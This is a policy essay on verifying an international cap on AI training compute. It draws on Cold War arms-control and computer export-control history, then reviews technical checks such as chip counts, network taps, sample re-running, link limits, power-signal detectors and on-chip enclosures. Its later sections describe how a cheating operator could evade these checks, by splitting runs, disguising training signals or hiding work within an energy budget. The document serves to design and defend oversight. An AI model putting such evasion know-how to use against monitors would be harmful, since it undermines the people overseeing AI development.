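The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian laboratories and factories that developed weapons on an enormous scale. In 1995 the member states began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

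American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and commercial secrets. Supporters replied that visits would make a cover story harder to maintain, even if they rarely produced proof. They also noted that the American government and drug companies had pressed for weaker visits, which had made the draft less able to detect cheating. Both sides had a point, because visits thorough enough to find a well-hidden programme would have worried the companies more.

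The technology made biological plants hard to inspect. A vaccine factory may keep a dangerous microbe for good reasons and grow it in the same steel tanks that a weapons programme would use. Staff can sterilise the tanks in hours. Because a small sample can grow into a large stock, inspectors have no useful equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards and cannot account for all the material.

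A data centre poses some of the same problems, since it can change its work quickly and contains valuable secrets. It is easier to monitor in one way, because a frontier training run needs a lot of equipment and electricity. This advantage shrinks as the cap falls. Exceeding a cap of 10^27 FLOP takes a large industrial site, but 16 chips in an office could reach a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, and inspectors would then face something closer to the biological problem.

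### The gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20, also assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked very similar, so the Soviet Union could have hidden banned missiles among lawful ones.

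The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each could keep inspectors at the gate of a factory in the other's country. From 1988, up to 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket factory in Magna, Utah. The Soviets had to declare any shipment large enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage. The Americans could measure vehicles and containers, look inside those that were big enough, and open a limited number of missile canisters each year.

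From 1990 the American inspectors had a better tool, an X-ray machine called CargoScan that was big enough for a railway wagon. It scanned an agreed part of each missile inside its sealed canister. The image showed internal dimensions that differed between the two missiles, without giving the Americans a complete picture of the SS-25. In March 1990 the Soviets shipped several missiles without a scan while the two governments were arguing about how to operate the machine. They settled the dispute, and monitoring continued until 2001, the full thirteen years allowed by the treaty.

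Inspectors could check Votkinsk without entering the assembly halls because every finished missile was large and had to leave through a gate, and because they knew exactly which two missile types they had to tell apart. New chips also have to leave their factory through a gate, so gate monitoring is a good model for counting them and following them to a declared data centre.

Monitoring a plant's gate is a poor model for finding forbidden training. A training run produces a file, which may never leave the data centre because the owner can run the model where it was trained. If the file does leave, it is easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive and can be sent over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under three minutes. A monitor at a data centre's gate would have to watch the cables and recognise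 forbidden work from traffic that the operator has good reason to encrypt.

Gate monitoring also covers only the gates in the agreement. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which came from a different manufacturer. American officials said Russia had disguised the missile's development by testing it at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles not meant for use on land, and at shorter range from a mobile one. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty. If the American account is right, each test looked lawful on its own, and the violation was apparent only when the two were considered together. An AI developer could similarly split a large training run into pieces that each stayed under the cap.

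### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Such defences need powerful radars, but so do space programmes. American and Soviet negotiators therefore set a numerical limit on large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically:

average power in watts × antenna area in square metres ≤ 3,000,000

A radar that emitted 10,000 watts through an antenna of 300 square metres would be at the limit. Radars above the limit were allowed in certain places, such as permitted missile-defence sites, and anywhere if they were for tracking objects in space or helping to verify agreements. Radars that warned of missile attack had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could not easily guide defences in the interior.

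In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The United States called it an illegal early-warning radar. The Soviet Union replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which would have made its size and location lawful.

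Both sides accepted that the radar was very large, so the number in the treaty could not settle the argument. The Americans had to infer the radar's purpose from its position, direction and close resemblance to a known early-warning radar at Pechora. In 1987 the Soviets let a group of American congressmen look round the unfinished site, but this did not resolve the dispute. The Soviets in turn accused the Americans of breaking the same treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain. Their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit that the Soviet radar was a violation until October 1989, after Moscow had agreed to dismantle it.

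Satellites could find the radar because it was enormous, stood in the open and took years to build. Its fixed direction also gave outsiders evidence of its purpose. Large data centres are just as visible from above, but their position and shape don't show whether they are training models or serving customers. Training FLOP is also harder to estimate from outside than the quantity the radar limit restricted, since a photograph at least shows an antenna's area.

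The Soviet Union claimed for six years that its Krasnoyarsk radar fell under the exception for space tracking. A developer could likewise claim that a general-purpose model fell under one of the exemptions that Scher and colleagues propose, such as the one for medical technology, and inspectors would have to examine its data and code to show otherwise. The long argument over the radar did little military harm because it never came into service, but a training run above the cap could finish within months, before the parties had agreed on its purpose. Scher and colleagues would require chips to be turned off in doubtful cases. Applied to Krasnoyarsk, that rule would have stopped construction in 1983, but it could also stop a hospital's lawful project if inspectors could not confirm its purpose.

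## Historical cases: export limits on computers during and after the Cold War

From 1958 to 1994, the United States and its allies jointly restricted the sale of computers to communist countries, and American limits on sales to Russia, China and others continued afterwards. These controls are the closest precedent for a compute cap, because the same computer could book hotel rooms or help design weapons. Western governments let some large machines into the Soviet Union if the seller supervised them. They also set performance thresholds above which an exporter needed special permission.

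### Supervised machines in the Soviet Union

The allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom. It had no treaty basis and no power of enforcement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed the consent of all the others. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. US exporters made about half the requests for exceptions, even though the United States pressed for the strictest embargo.

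In 1970 the United States vetoed the British company ICL's sale of two computers to the Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, near Moscow, which had the world's most powerful particle accelerator. According to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls, it could do so because the machines contained American parts. The prime minister, Edward Heath, appealed to President Nixon, arguing that such sales mattered more to Britain's smaller economy. Nixon gave way, but Britain had to support tight controls on computers at CoCom's next review. In July 1971 Heath told Parliament that the machines were worth over £5 million and that the contract would ensure their use "solely for peaceful purposes" (Hansard, 1971). He did not say what the conditions were or who would check them.

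In 1975, IBM wanted to supply a reservation system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency, and American officials spelled out conditions to prevent other uses. Ellsworth (1975), in *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*, sent the commerce secretary a task force's report on these safeguards. One of the system's two processors would handle live bookings while the other did background work and stood by in case the first failed. An outside observer would have been very unlikely to notice secret work on the standby processor. The larger model in the plan was rated at 43 million bits per second, above CoCom's normal limit of 32 million. The White House had raised the American limit from 8 million to 32 million in 1974, in *U. S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*.

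The task force first looked for a way to make the processors useless for weapons work. One option was to disable arithmetic on decimal numbers, which weapons design needs but bookings do not. This would have cost about $50,000, but IBM would then have had to adapt every later update for two unique machines. Soviet engineers could also have restored the function with a master disc from a similar computer and a small wiring change. Another option, slowing the larger processor, would have required about $3 million of new software. The task force concluded that no feasible change to the processors would help. It recommended halving the disk drives from 48 to 24 and supervising the site.

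Under the proposed terms, Intourist would promise to use the system only for civil purposes. IBM staff would work at the site for at least three years, and after that until Intourist's own business took up at least 75% of the system. They could enter at any time and read any program's documentation. Each month Intourist would send the American embassy a report, countersigned by IBM, that used figures from the computer's own accounting software to show how much time each processor spent on bookings, maintenance and software development, and how much it sat idle. If Intourist failed to properly account for more than 25% of the running time, the American government could demand further records and ask IBM to make visits at unusual hours. After the first year, IBM would keep no more than four months of spare parts at the site, so the United States could punish a violation by cutting off supplies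 and support.

The task force expected these terms to be reasonably effective against large-scale military use, but it found no safeguard against the KGB, which could use the system to track travellers during normal operation. Tracking needed the same data and operations as the permitted use. Inspectors under a compute cap would have similar trouble telling post-training from commercial use, because post-training consists largely of inference.

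A 25% tolerance would also be far too high for AI. At Colossus 1, 25% of a year's computing is about 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost enough for a training run that reaches a cap of 10^27 FLOP.

The task force added that safeguards reduce the chance of misuse but do not eliminate it, so an undetected diversion becomes more likely as more sites rely on them. If each site had a 2% chance of an undetected diversion in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one across 50 sites would be 64%.

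There is little evidence of how well supervision worked. The task force proposed terms but did not report results, and Ellsworth had serious doubts about approving the sale. IBM would have been supervising its own customer, so it would have had a commercial reason to avoid accusing that customer of violations. Even a computer that did only its licensed job could help the military. The American government had already approved one for the Kama River truck factory, and the Soviet army later used the factory's trucks in its invasion of Afghanistan. Safeguards also applied only to lawful sales. Kuchment, a historian of Soviet science, describes how real and phony companies in Europe and elsewhere illegally shipped American VAX computers to the Soviet bloc.

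By the early 1990s the American rules for the most powerful machines were much stricter. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a study by American and Russian specialists, describes the Supercomputer Safeguards Plan. Operators had to keep people from restricted countries away from the machine, decide which programs could run, keep the machine off all networks and inspect its usage logs daily. Goodman and colleagues judged that the plan did control access, but noted that the logs show which programs ran, for how long and for whom, not what problem a program was solving. That gap matters less for a compute cap, which limits how much computing a training run uses, whatever its purpose.

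### Thresholds from 195 to 190,000

The safeguards plan applied to computers rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. Officials calculated the rating from a machine's specifications, not from tests. They counted a 64-bit operation in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. Where processors shared one memory, they counted the first in full and each of the others at 75%, so a machine with 32 identical processors had 24.25 times the rating of a machine with one.

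The official definition of a supercomputer rose from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS in September 1993, according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. Licensing rules changed more slowly. The threshold for most exports was 1,500 MTOPS until January 1996, according to Johnson's (2000) testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office. The government then sorted countries into four tiers. About 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, were in tier 3, where military buyers faced a lower threshold than civilian ones.

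| Date | Level (MTOPS) | What it triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 | Supercomputer safeguards |
| Until January 1996 | 1,500 | A licence for most exports |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian | A licence for tier 3 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 | Advance notice of sales to tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | A licence for tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A licence for tier 3 |

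GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports the last increase. The licensing threshold for military buyers in tier 3 rose 95-fold in six years, doubling about every eleven months.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only floating-point operations of at least 64 bits, and gives ordinary processors a third of the weight of the vector processors in traditional supercomputers. The new threshold for countries such as China was 0.75 weighted teraflops, equal to 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second on ordinary processors. A single H100 can perform more than ten times as many operations per second.

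### Why the thresholds kept rising

Ordinary processors were overtaking the machines that the export rules were meant to control. By 1992 manufacturers had made over a million transputers, a British type of chip designed to work in groups. Goodman and colleagues observed that tens or hundreds of such microprocessors fitted in a suitcase, and that users replaced faulty ones instead of calling the manufacturer. They recommended greatly reducing controls on any technology that had sold 100,000 or more units, unless there was a compelling reason to keep them. In a critique of chip controls, the think tank CEPA recalls that Apple joked about the problem in a 1999 television commercial about a "dangerous" Mac. The desktop computer exceeded the threshold of 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second).

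Buyers could also link several uncontrolled machines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had replaced a Cray supercomputer with a group of IBM workstations by the time Goodman and colleagues wrote. Some of the software for running one program across many machines was free. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled individual computers and could not stop countries from linking weaker ones. GAO also judged MTOPS an outdated and invalid measure, and recommended that the government have experts assess alternatives.

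Sellers had a strong interest in higher thresholds, and governments listened to them. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reports that the Bush administration defended the 2002 increase by arguing that machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be sold in large numbers, and that other countries would sell large systems if American firms did not. Under the formula for shared memory, a 32-processor machine reached 190,000 MTOPS if each processor was rated at about 7,800. Commercial machines were getting more processors as well as faster ones, which helps explain why the threshold rose faster than the performance of a single chip.

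### A test for whether a threshold can work

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, asked when a performance threshold is worth having. Some important military work must require powerful computers, hostile countries must be capable of doing that work, and the computers must have features that let governments control them. A workable threshold then has to satisfy:

highest level that governments cannot control < threshold < lowest level at which important military uses begin

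If the threshold is too low, exporters lose sales while buyers get equivalent machines elsewhere. A threshold that is too high allows the export of computers powerful enough for important military uses. Once computers that powerful are too widely available to control, no threshold can prevent those uses.

According to GAO, the 1995 study estimated that exports of computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled, and projected that this level would rise to 7,000 by 1997. Many American national security programs used machines of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above, so there was little room for a threshold between the two levels. By GAO's account, the study warned that controls below 7,000 would become "increasingly ineffectual", damage the credibility of export controls and burden the industry. The study formed much of the basis for the policy President Clinton announced in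 October 1995. GAO later objected that it gave too little evidence that these machines were uncontrollable and did not assess what countries of concern could do with them.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, asked whether the same conditions still held and where a threshold could go. When the Commerce Department released the study, it highlighted the finding that the technology was advancing at "an astounding rate". By 2002 the threshold for China was 190,000 MTOPS, 19 times the 10,000 MTOPS that had marked demanding military work in 1995. Controls above that level may still have been useful, since some military calculations benefit from any increase in computing power. But GAO found that the government had justified the new level mainly by the availability of computers, the lower half of the test,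 without properly examining their military uses.

### Whether AI chips would go the same way

AI chips fail the 100,000-unit rule, with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. But the rule was a rough guide to how many makers and sellers a government would have to watch. More than a dozen companies made workstations in 1992, and nearly two dozen built systems from transputers. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, depend on TSMC, three memory companies and ASML, so governments have a much better chance of controlling new supply. ICL's reliance on American parts gave the United States similar power over it. Controlling the supply of AI chips also depends on allies being willing to lose sales, which Britain often was not.

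Price is another difference. Workstations cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a modest number could replace a supercomputer. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 145,000 H100s, which would cost roughly $4.5 billion at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16. It would be hard to narrow this gap with cheaper chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does about a sixth as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 and lacks the high-bandwidth memory and fast links that large training runs rely on.

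Clustering undermined the old rules because they applied to each machine separately. The US chip thresholds in use since 2022 also apply to individual chips. A compute cap applies to the total operations in a training run, however many machines share the work, and faster chips do not make a fixed total obsolete as they did the 2,000 MTOPS threshold. Inspectors would still have to find the machines and establish that they were working together, even when a developer spread the training over several sites.

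Software is now barely an obstacle to clustering. In 1994 Goodman and colleagues thought governments could still control the software for large parallel machines because it was so hard to write. Anyone can now download free software for training a model across thousands of chips. Withholding spare parts and support, the penalty proposed for Intourist, would work slowly against an owner who had bought extra chips in advance.

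The 1995 test can be adapted to a compute cap by defining the uncontrollable level as the largest training run somebody could complete on chips no government is watching. Suppose governments cannot reliably find clusters of 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million. At 40% of peak speed, one such cluster would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues would fail the lower half of the test. The same cluster would need 79 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A cap at that level would fail only if governments overlooked clusters about a hundred times larger, which could finish in less than a year.

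A cap on training compute would have to be below the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous model, and nobody knows how large that run is. In 1995 analysts could find out which computers American weapons designers used, but no comparable record exists for AI systems more capable than any yet built. The range of workable computer thresholds narrowed mainly because the performance of computers too widely available to control rose. With AI, better training methods would also reduce the compute needed to produce a dangerous model, so the range for a workable cap could narrow from above as well as below.

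## Technical tests: telling a training run from commercial computing

Inspectors enforcing a cap on training runs need to know what the chips in a declared data centre are doing. In an ordinary large training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of calculation and communication for weeks, which looks quite different from answering a stream of customer requests. Reinforcement learning is much harder to classify because it consists largely of generating text, which is also what commercial AI services do.

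### How much of reinforcement learning is inference

In reinforcement learning, generating the model's answers for the developer to grade usually takes most of the training time. *History Rhymes* (2025), a paper on speeding up such training, reports that this step took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. The share exceeded 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026), a survey, cites measurements from roughly 70% to over 90%.

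Generation's share of the FLOP is much smaller than its share of the time. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so generation accounts for 25% of the total if the developer trains once on every token. If the developer discards half the attempts, the share rises to 40%. Generation is slow because the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory (*SortedRL*, 2026).

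Inspectors who checked chips at random moments would therefore mostly find them generating text. A treaty could count all text generated for training, as the definition by Scher and colleagues seems to do, but inspectors would then have to know what each piece of text was for. A company may also save its model's answers to customers and train on them later, so commercial work can become part of a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of possible controls, warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

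Whatever limit a treaty sets, inspectors have to establish that the declared work is what the operator says it is and that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, treats these as separate problems because a method that solves one often does not solve the other.

### Counting chips and auditing their time

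The simplest method is physical inspection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately. A count shows the maximum computing a site could do and discloses little about the site beyond its size and layout, but it does not show what the chips ran.

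To fill that gap, the operator would record how every chip is used at all times, much as a nuclear plant accounts for its uranium. Inspectors would need other methods to check these records.

Exempting small sites would save effort, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. The size of this risk depends on the cap. A single site with 5,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would need 16 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only six days to reach 10^24.

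### Recording traffic and re-running samples

An inspector can check a declaration by repeating part of the declared work. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would later have to show that the snapshot came from a declared training run.

Baker and colleagues describe a version that does not rely on data reported by the chips. Taps on the network cables would record a random sample of the data passing between machines. Inspectors would then pick short stretches of work at random, and the operator would hand over the model, code and inputs for each. A separate computer trusted by both sides would repeat the calculation and compare the result with the recorded data.

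*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that captures everything entering and leaving a data centre but gives inspectors only hashes of it. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. The data can't feasibly be recovered from the hash, but changing even one character of the data would produce a different hash. The device would make it harder to get the results of forbidden training out of the building unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the training. Extra taps on the links between chips could record the calculations themselves.

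The lower the cap, the more samples inspectors need. Suppose they can pick any moment from a year's records at Colossus 1, the data centre with 300,000 H100-equivalents, and can always recognise a false record. If the chips run at 40% of peak, a run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 26% of the site's yearly capacity, and ten random samples would have a 95% chance of hitting it. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 0.026%, and inspectors would need about 11,400 samples for the same chance.

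Repeating a calculation often gives slightly different numbers, even when nobody has cheated. Chips round their results, so (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c). *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of the additions depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests a server is handling at once. A tiny difference can change one word of a model's answer and then everything after it.

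*TAO* (2025) deals with this by accepting results that fall within a calculated margin for each operation, but the margin also gives a dishonest operator some room to depart from the declared work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, therefore tried to reproduce inference exactly. This was possible in tests of two widely used inference programs if the operator had recorded the right information and the software avoided certain operations whose order can vary. It did not require settings that slow the service. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduced the rounding of several Nvidia chips without identical hardware. The rounding errors help identify which hardware and software produced an answer.

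*OVIG* (2026) uses re-running to check post-training that a customer pays another company to do. The provider commits to the final parameters and keeps enough information to restart from intermediate points, and an audit committee replays selected intervals. This checks whether the provider did the training it was paid for, but does not show whether it carried out another training run elsewhere in the building.

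In principle, an operator could hand over only a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct and reveals nothing else. According to *TAO*, such proofs are still orders of magnitude too slow for realistic models. Re-running the calculation takes much less computation, but it depends on a shared trusted computer, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Limiting the links between chips

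Governments could connect chips in a way that makes large training runs impractical, instead of checking what the chips have done. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The outside links would be fast enough for customers' text but too slow for the data that chips exchange in training.

Groups of chips send out far more data when they train a model together than when they serve it to users. In ordinary training of a model with 100 billion parameters, the groups must exchange a correction for every parameter at each update, or about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per correction. A group serving 100,000 tokens a second sends out less than a megabyte of text a second. If each group's outside link were limited to 10 megabytes a second, one exchange would take 5.6 hours, and a large training run needs many thousands of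 exchanges. The limit would also slow reinforcement learning across several groups, because each group needs the updated parameters before it writes new attempts. Inspectors could apply the limit without deciding what any piece of text was for.

New training methods that need a hundredth of the link capacity would cut the exchange to about 200 seconds. Regulators could respond by requiring slower links, but this would hurt services that send images or video. Each group of 128 H100s could also train a model by itself. At 40% of peak performance, a group would take about 620 years to reach 10^27 FLOP but 226 days to reach 10^24.

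*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares fixed groups of chips with an adjustable limit on how many chips may connect. An adjustable limit would let a regulator permit an approved training run without rewiring the building, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody else could change it.

Inspectors would see the wiring and the link settings but no models or customer data. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and continuous monitoring. They base this estimate on an analysis of the design rather than a trial in a working data centre.

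### Recognising training from electrical signals

A chip draws power and uses memory in different patterns during training and inference. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used labelled examples to train a program to recognise these patterns from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use.

An operator can use software to falsify such readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped an external sensor around the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. The clearest sign of training was a dip in power draw when the chip updated the parameters, a step in which it mostly moves data to and from memory.

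Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a similar sensor on an H200 but gave the detector no examples of training. It learned only the pattern of the permitted work (reading prompts, generating answers and idling) and raised an alarm when the current departed from that pattern. This avoids having to guess in advance how someone might disguise training.

A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates such a meter. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate together and then pause to communicate, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls at the same rate. The paper's program needs at least two power readings a second, which it splits into 16-second frames. It then searches for a rhythm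 that stands out in every frame, even if its frequency drifts.

| Test | Equipment | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine models of Nvidia chip, up to eight chips together | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 98.2% classified correctly; 3.1% of other work mistaken for training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 five-second recordings, 17 language models | 97% classified correctly |
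| Kimpson | One H200 | 23.4 hours, one very small model | All 188 hidden episodes of training detected; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | Five-minute records, 200 of each kind per setting | At least 96% of undisguised training detected; 1% false alarms |

These are good results for inexpensive equipment, but small error rates matter more at a large site. If 3.1% of 300,000 chips serving customers were mistaken for chips in training, about 9,000 would be wrongly flagged at any moment. If each chip produced false alarms at the rate Kimpson found, there would be about 34,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a forbidden run would set them off on thousands of chips at once, but a software update could also change the signal on that many chips.

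Kimpson's false-alarm rate is uncertain because the test included less than half an hour of normal customer service, and idle time made up the rest. An alarm also means only that a chip ran something undeclared. When Kimpson ran ordinary non-AI programs without declaring them, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. A cloud company whose customers run new software every day would have to keep recording examples of permitted work, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a long list of them. The recordings also need to cover several days. In one check, a short recording from a single session caused false alarms on 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

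Incomplete or corrupted recordings can also make the detector miss training without any sign that it has failed. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with work they know is forbidden.

Neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson tested reinforcement learning. The detector for whole buildings is meant to detect training in which the chips work in sync, and it would also respond to smaller training runs that a treaty allowed. Some commercial work that processes requests in large batches may produce a similar pattern.

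Power use can also help to estimate how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the researchers ask how much undeclared work an operator could add before the electricity bill became impossible to explain. Put simply, the energy budget allows:

hidden share ≤ [h × (r_high − r_low) + u] ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity the operator declares, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation. u is the uncertainty in energy used for cooling and idling, per operation of total capacity, and r_hidden is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. If h is 0.5, r_high is 1, r_low is 0.6, u is 0.05 and r_hidden is 0.5, the operator could hide work equal to half the site's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

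On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, power records alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of declared capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a number format that the chip processes faster. Under the tightest restrictions, which included re-running the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to Colossus 1, the hidden work could total about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP over a year at peak capacity. This is slightly more than Grok 4's training run and just over half of a 10^27 FLOP cap, so power records could support a 10^27 cap but not a 10^24 cap.

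### Building the checks into chips

A chip can report on its own work in more detail than any external sensor can. Some AI chips can already block unapproved software from starting or keep data encrypted while in use. Baker and colleagues describe how such a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Inspectors could check the certificate without seeing the code or data. Developers have already built a limited version of this system.

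The main difficulty is preventing the owner from tampering with the chip. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable Intel and AMD security features in 2024. A flaw in the circuits usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about five times that computing capacity.

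A separate device beside the chip would be easier to secure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processor could sign statements about the chip's work or block work that breaks the rules. Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers a cheaper enclosure that only shows signs of tampering. The cheaper version would suit sites that inspectors visit often, if misuse does not have to be stopped at once.

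In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the wider programme as being at an early design stage.

Researchers have also studied whether inspectors can learn anything from a chip when they trust neither the chip nor the computer it is plugged into. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) studies puzzles that take longer to solve when the chip is busy with other work. A slow solution may reveal that a supposedly idle chip is in use, but not what it is doing.

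### Switching chips off

Chips are easiest to verify when they are switched off. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors at the site would continuously confirm that the chips were off, or the parties could approve another method. Inspectors could disconnect the power, seal the racks and monitor the power supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running at full power would add about 7 megawatts, which an ordinary meter would easily record. Inspectors would need no new technology and would learn nothing about models or customers.

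The owner would lose all income from the chips that were switched off. An agreement could limit the shutdown to part of a site, or to chips whose work inspectors could not check. Operators would then have a strong commercial reason to cooperate with the other methods.

### What operators would have to give up

AI companies worry most about their models' parameters, which are worth billions of dollars and easy to copy. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of the trusted computer used for re-running work. The inspecting government would supply and secure the machines, while the operator would control the room and everything that left it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If the operator let out only 1,000 bits a day, leaking the whole model would take 44 million years. But 1,000 bits are enough to reveal when a company plans to release its next model,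 the kind of small secret that Daley expects governments to worry about.

To repeat a piece of inference, the trusted computer needs the customer's actual prompt, so the operator must store prompts until inspectors have chosen their samples. A hospital's or bank's contract may require the AI company to delete them sooner. Encryption and hashes protect the stored data, but such contracts would still have to change.

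Electrical sensors do not store prompts, but their readings can still leak information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals to recover a model's design and parameters, and other work that reconstructed users' text. In their own tests, the detector did almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, which suggests that a less detailed sensor could partly solve the problem. They did not test how much private information the reduced signal would still contain.

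Most of the proposed checks don't have to interrupt the service. Rahman and Tajdari found no measurable slowdown from reading the chips' built-in sensors, while a detailed profiling tool used in earlier work made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. An external sensor clamps around a cable. A network tap adds some delay, and the fingerprinting proposal sets a very small delay as a design goal. Enclosures that destroy a chip when someone tampers with it carry a greater risk, because a false trigger or an attack on the device could shut down a lawful business.

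Re-running samples should be affordable. Repeating 0.1% of the work at Colossus 1 would take about 300 H100-equivalents, or roughly $9 million of chips at 2025 prices, plus the cost of securing them. Sites that handle military secrets are harder to accommodate, so Scher and colleagues would allow different methods depending on a site's sensitivity. This might make the treaty acceptable to defence ministries, but inspectors would have the least information about the chips that a government wanted to hide.

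### What the tests show about a state that cheats

The researchers who built the detectors also tried to fool them. In the hardest cases, disguises cut detection on real chips to between 43% and 88%, and in the simulated data centre 13% of disguised runs escaped detection for a full day. Improved detectors recovered some of the loss.

In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising a training run also reduced its speed by 28% to 69%, so a run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The most successful disguise in the simulation required 93% more compute when the researchers tried it on a small model. If the same were true of a frontier run, Colossus 1 would need about 185 days instead of 96 to match the capability of a 10^27 FLOP model. Even if inspectors missed some disguises, the delay would give them more time to find evidence by other means.

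A government could spend years practising against the same detector, and it might control the chips, the software and the building. These researchers did not give their hypothetical cheats those advantages. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector, and Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the readings. That assumption is fair for a customer who rents chips from a cloud company, but unsafe for a state that owns them.

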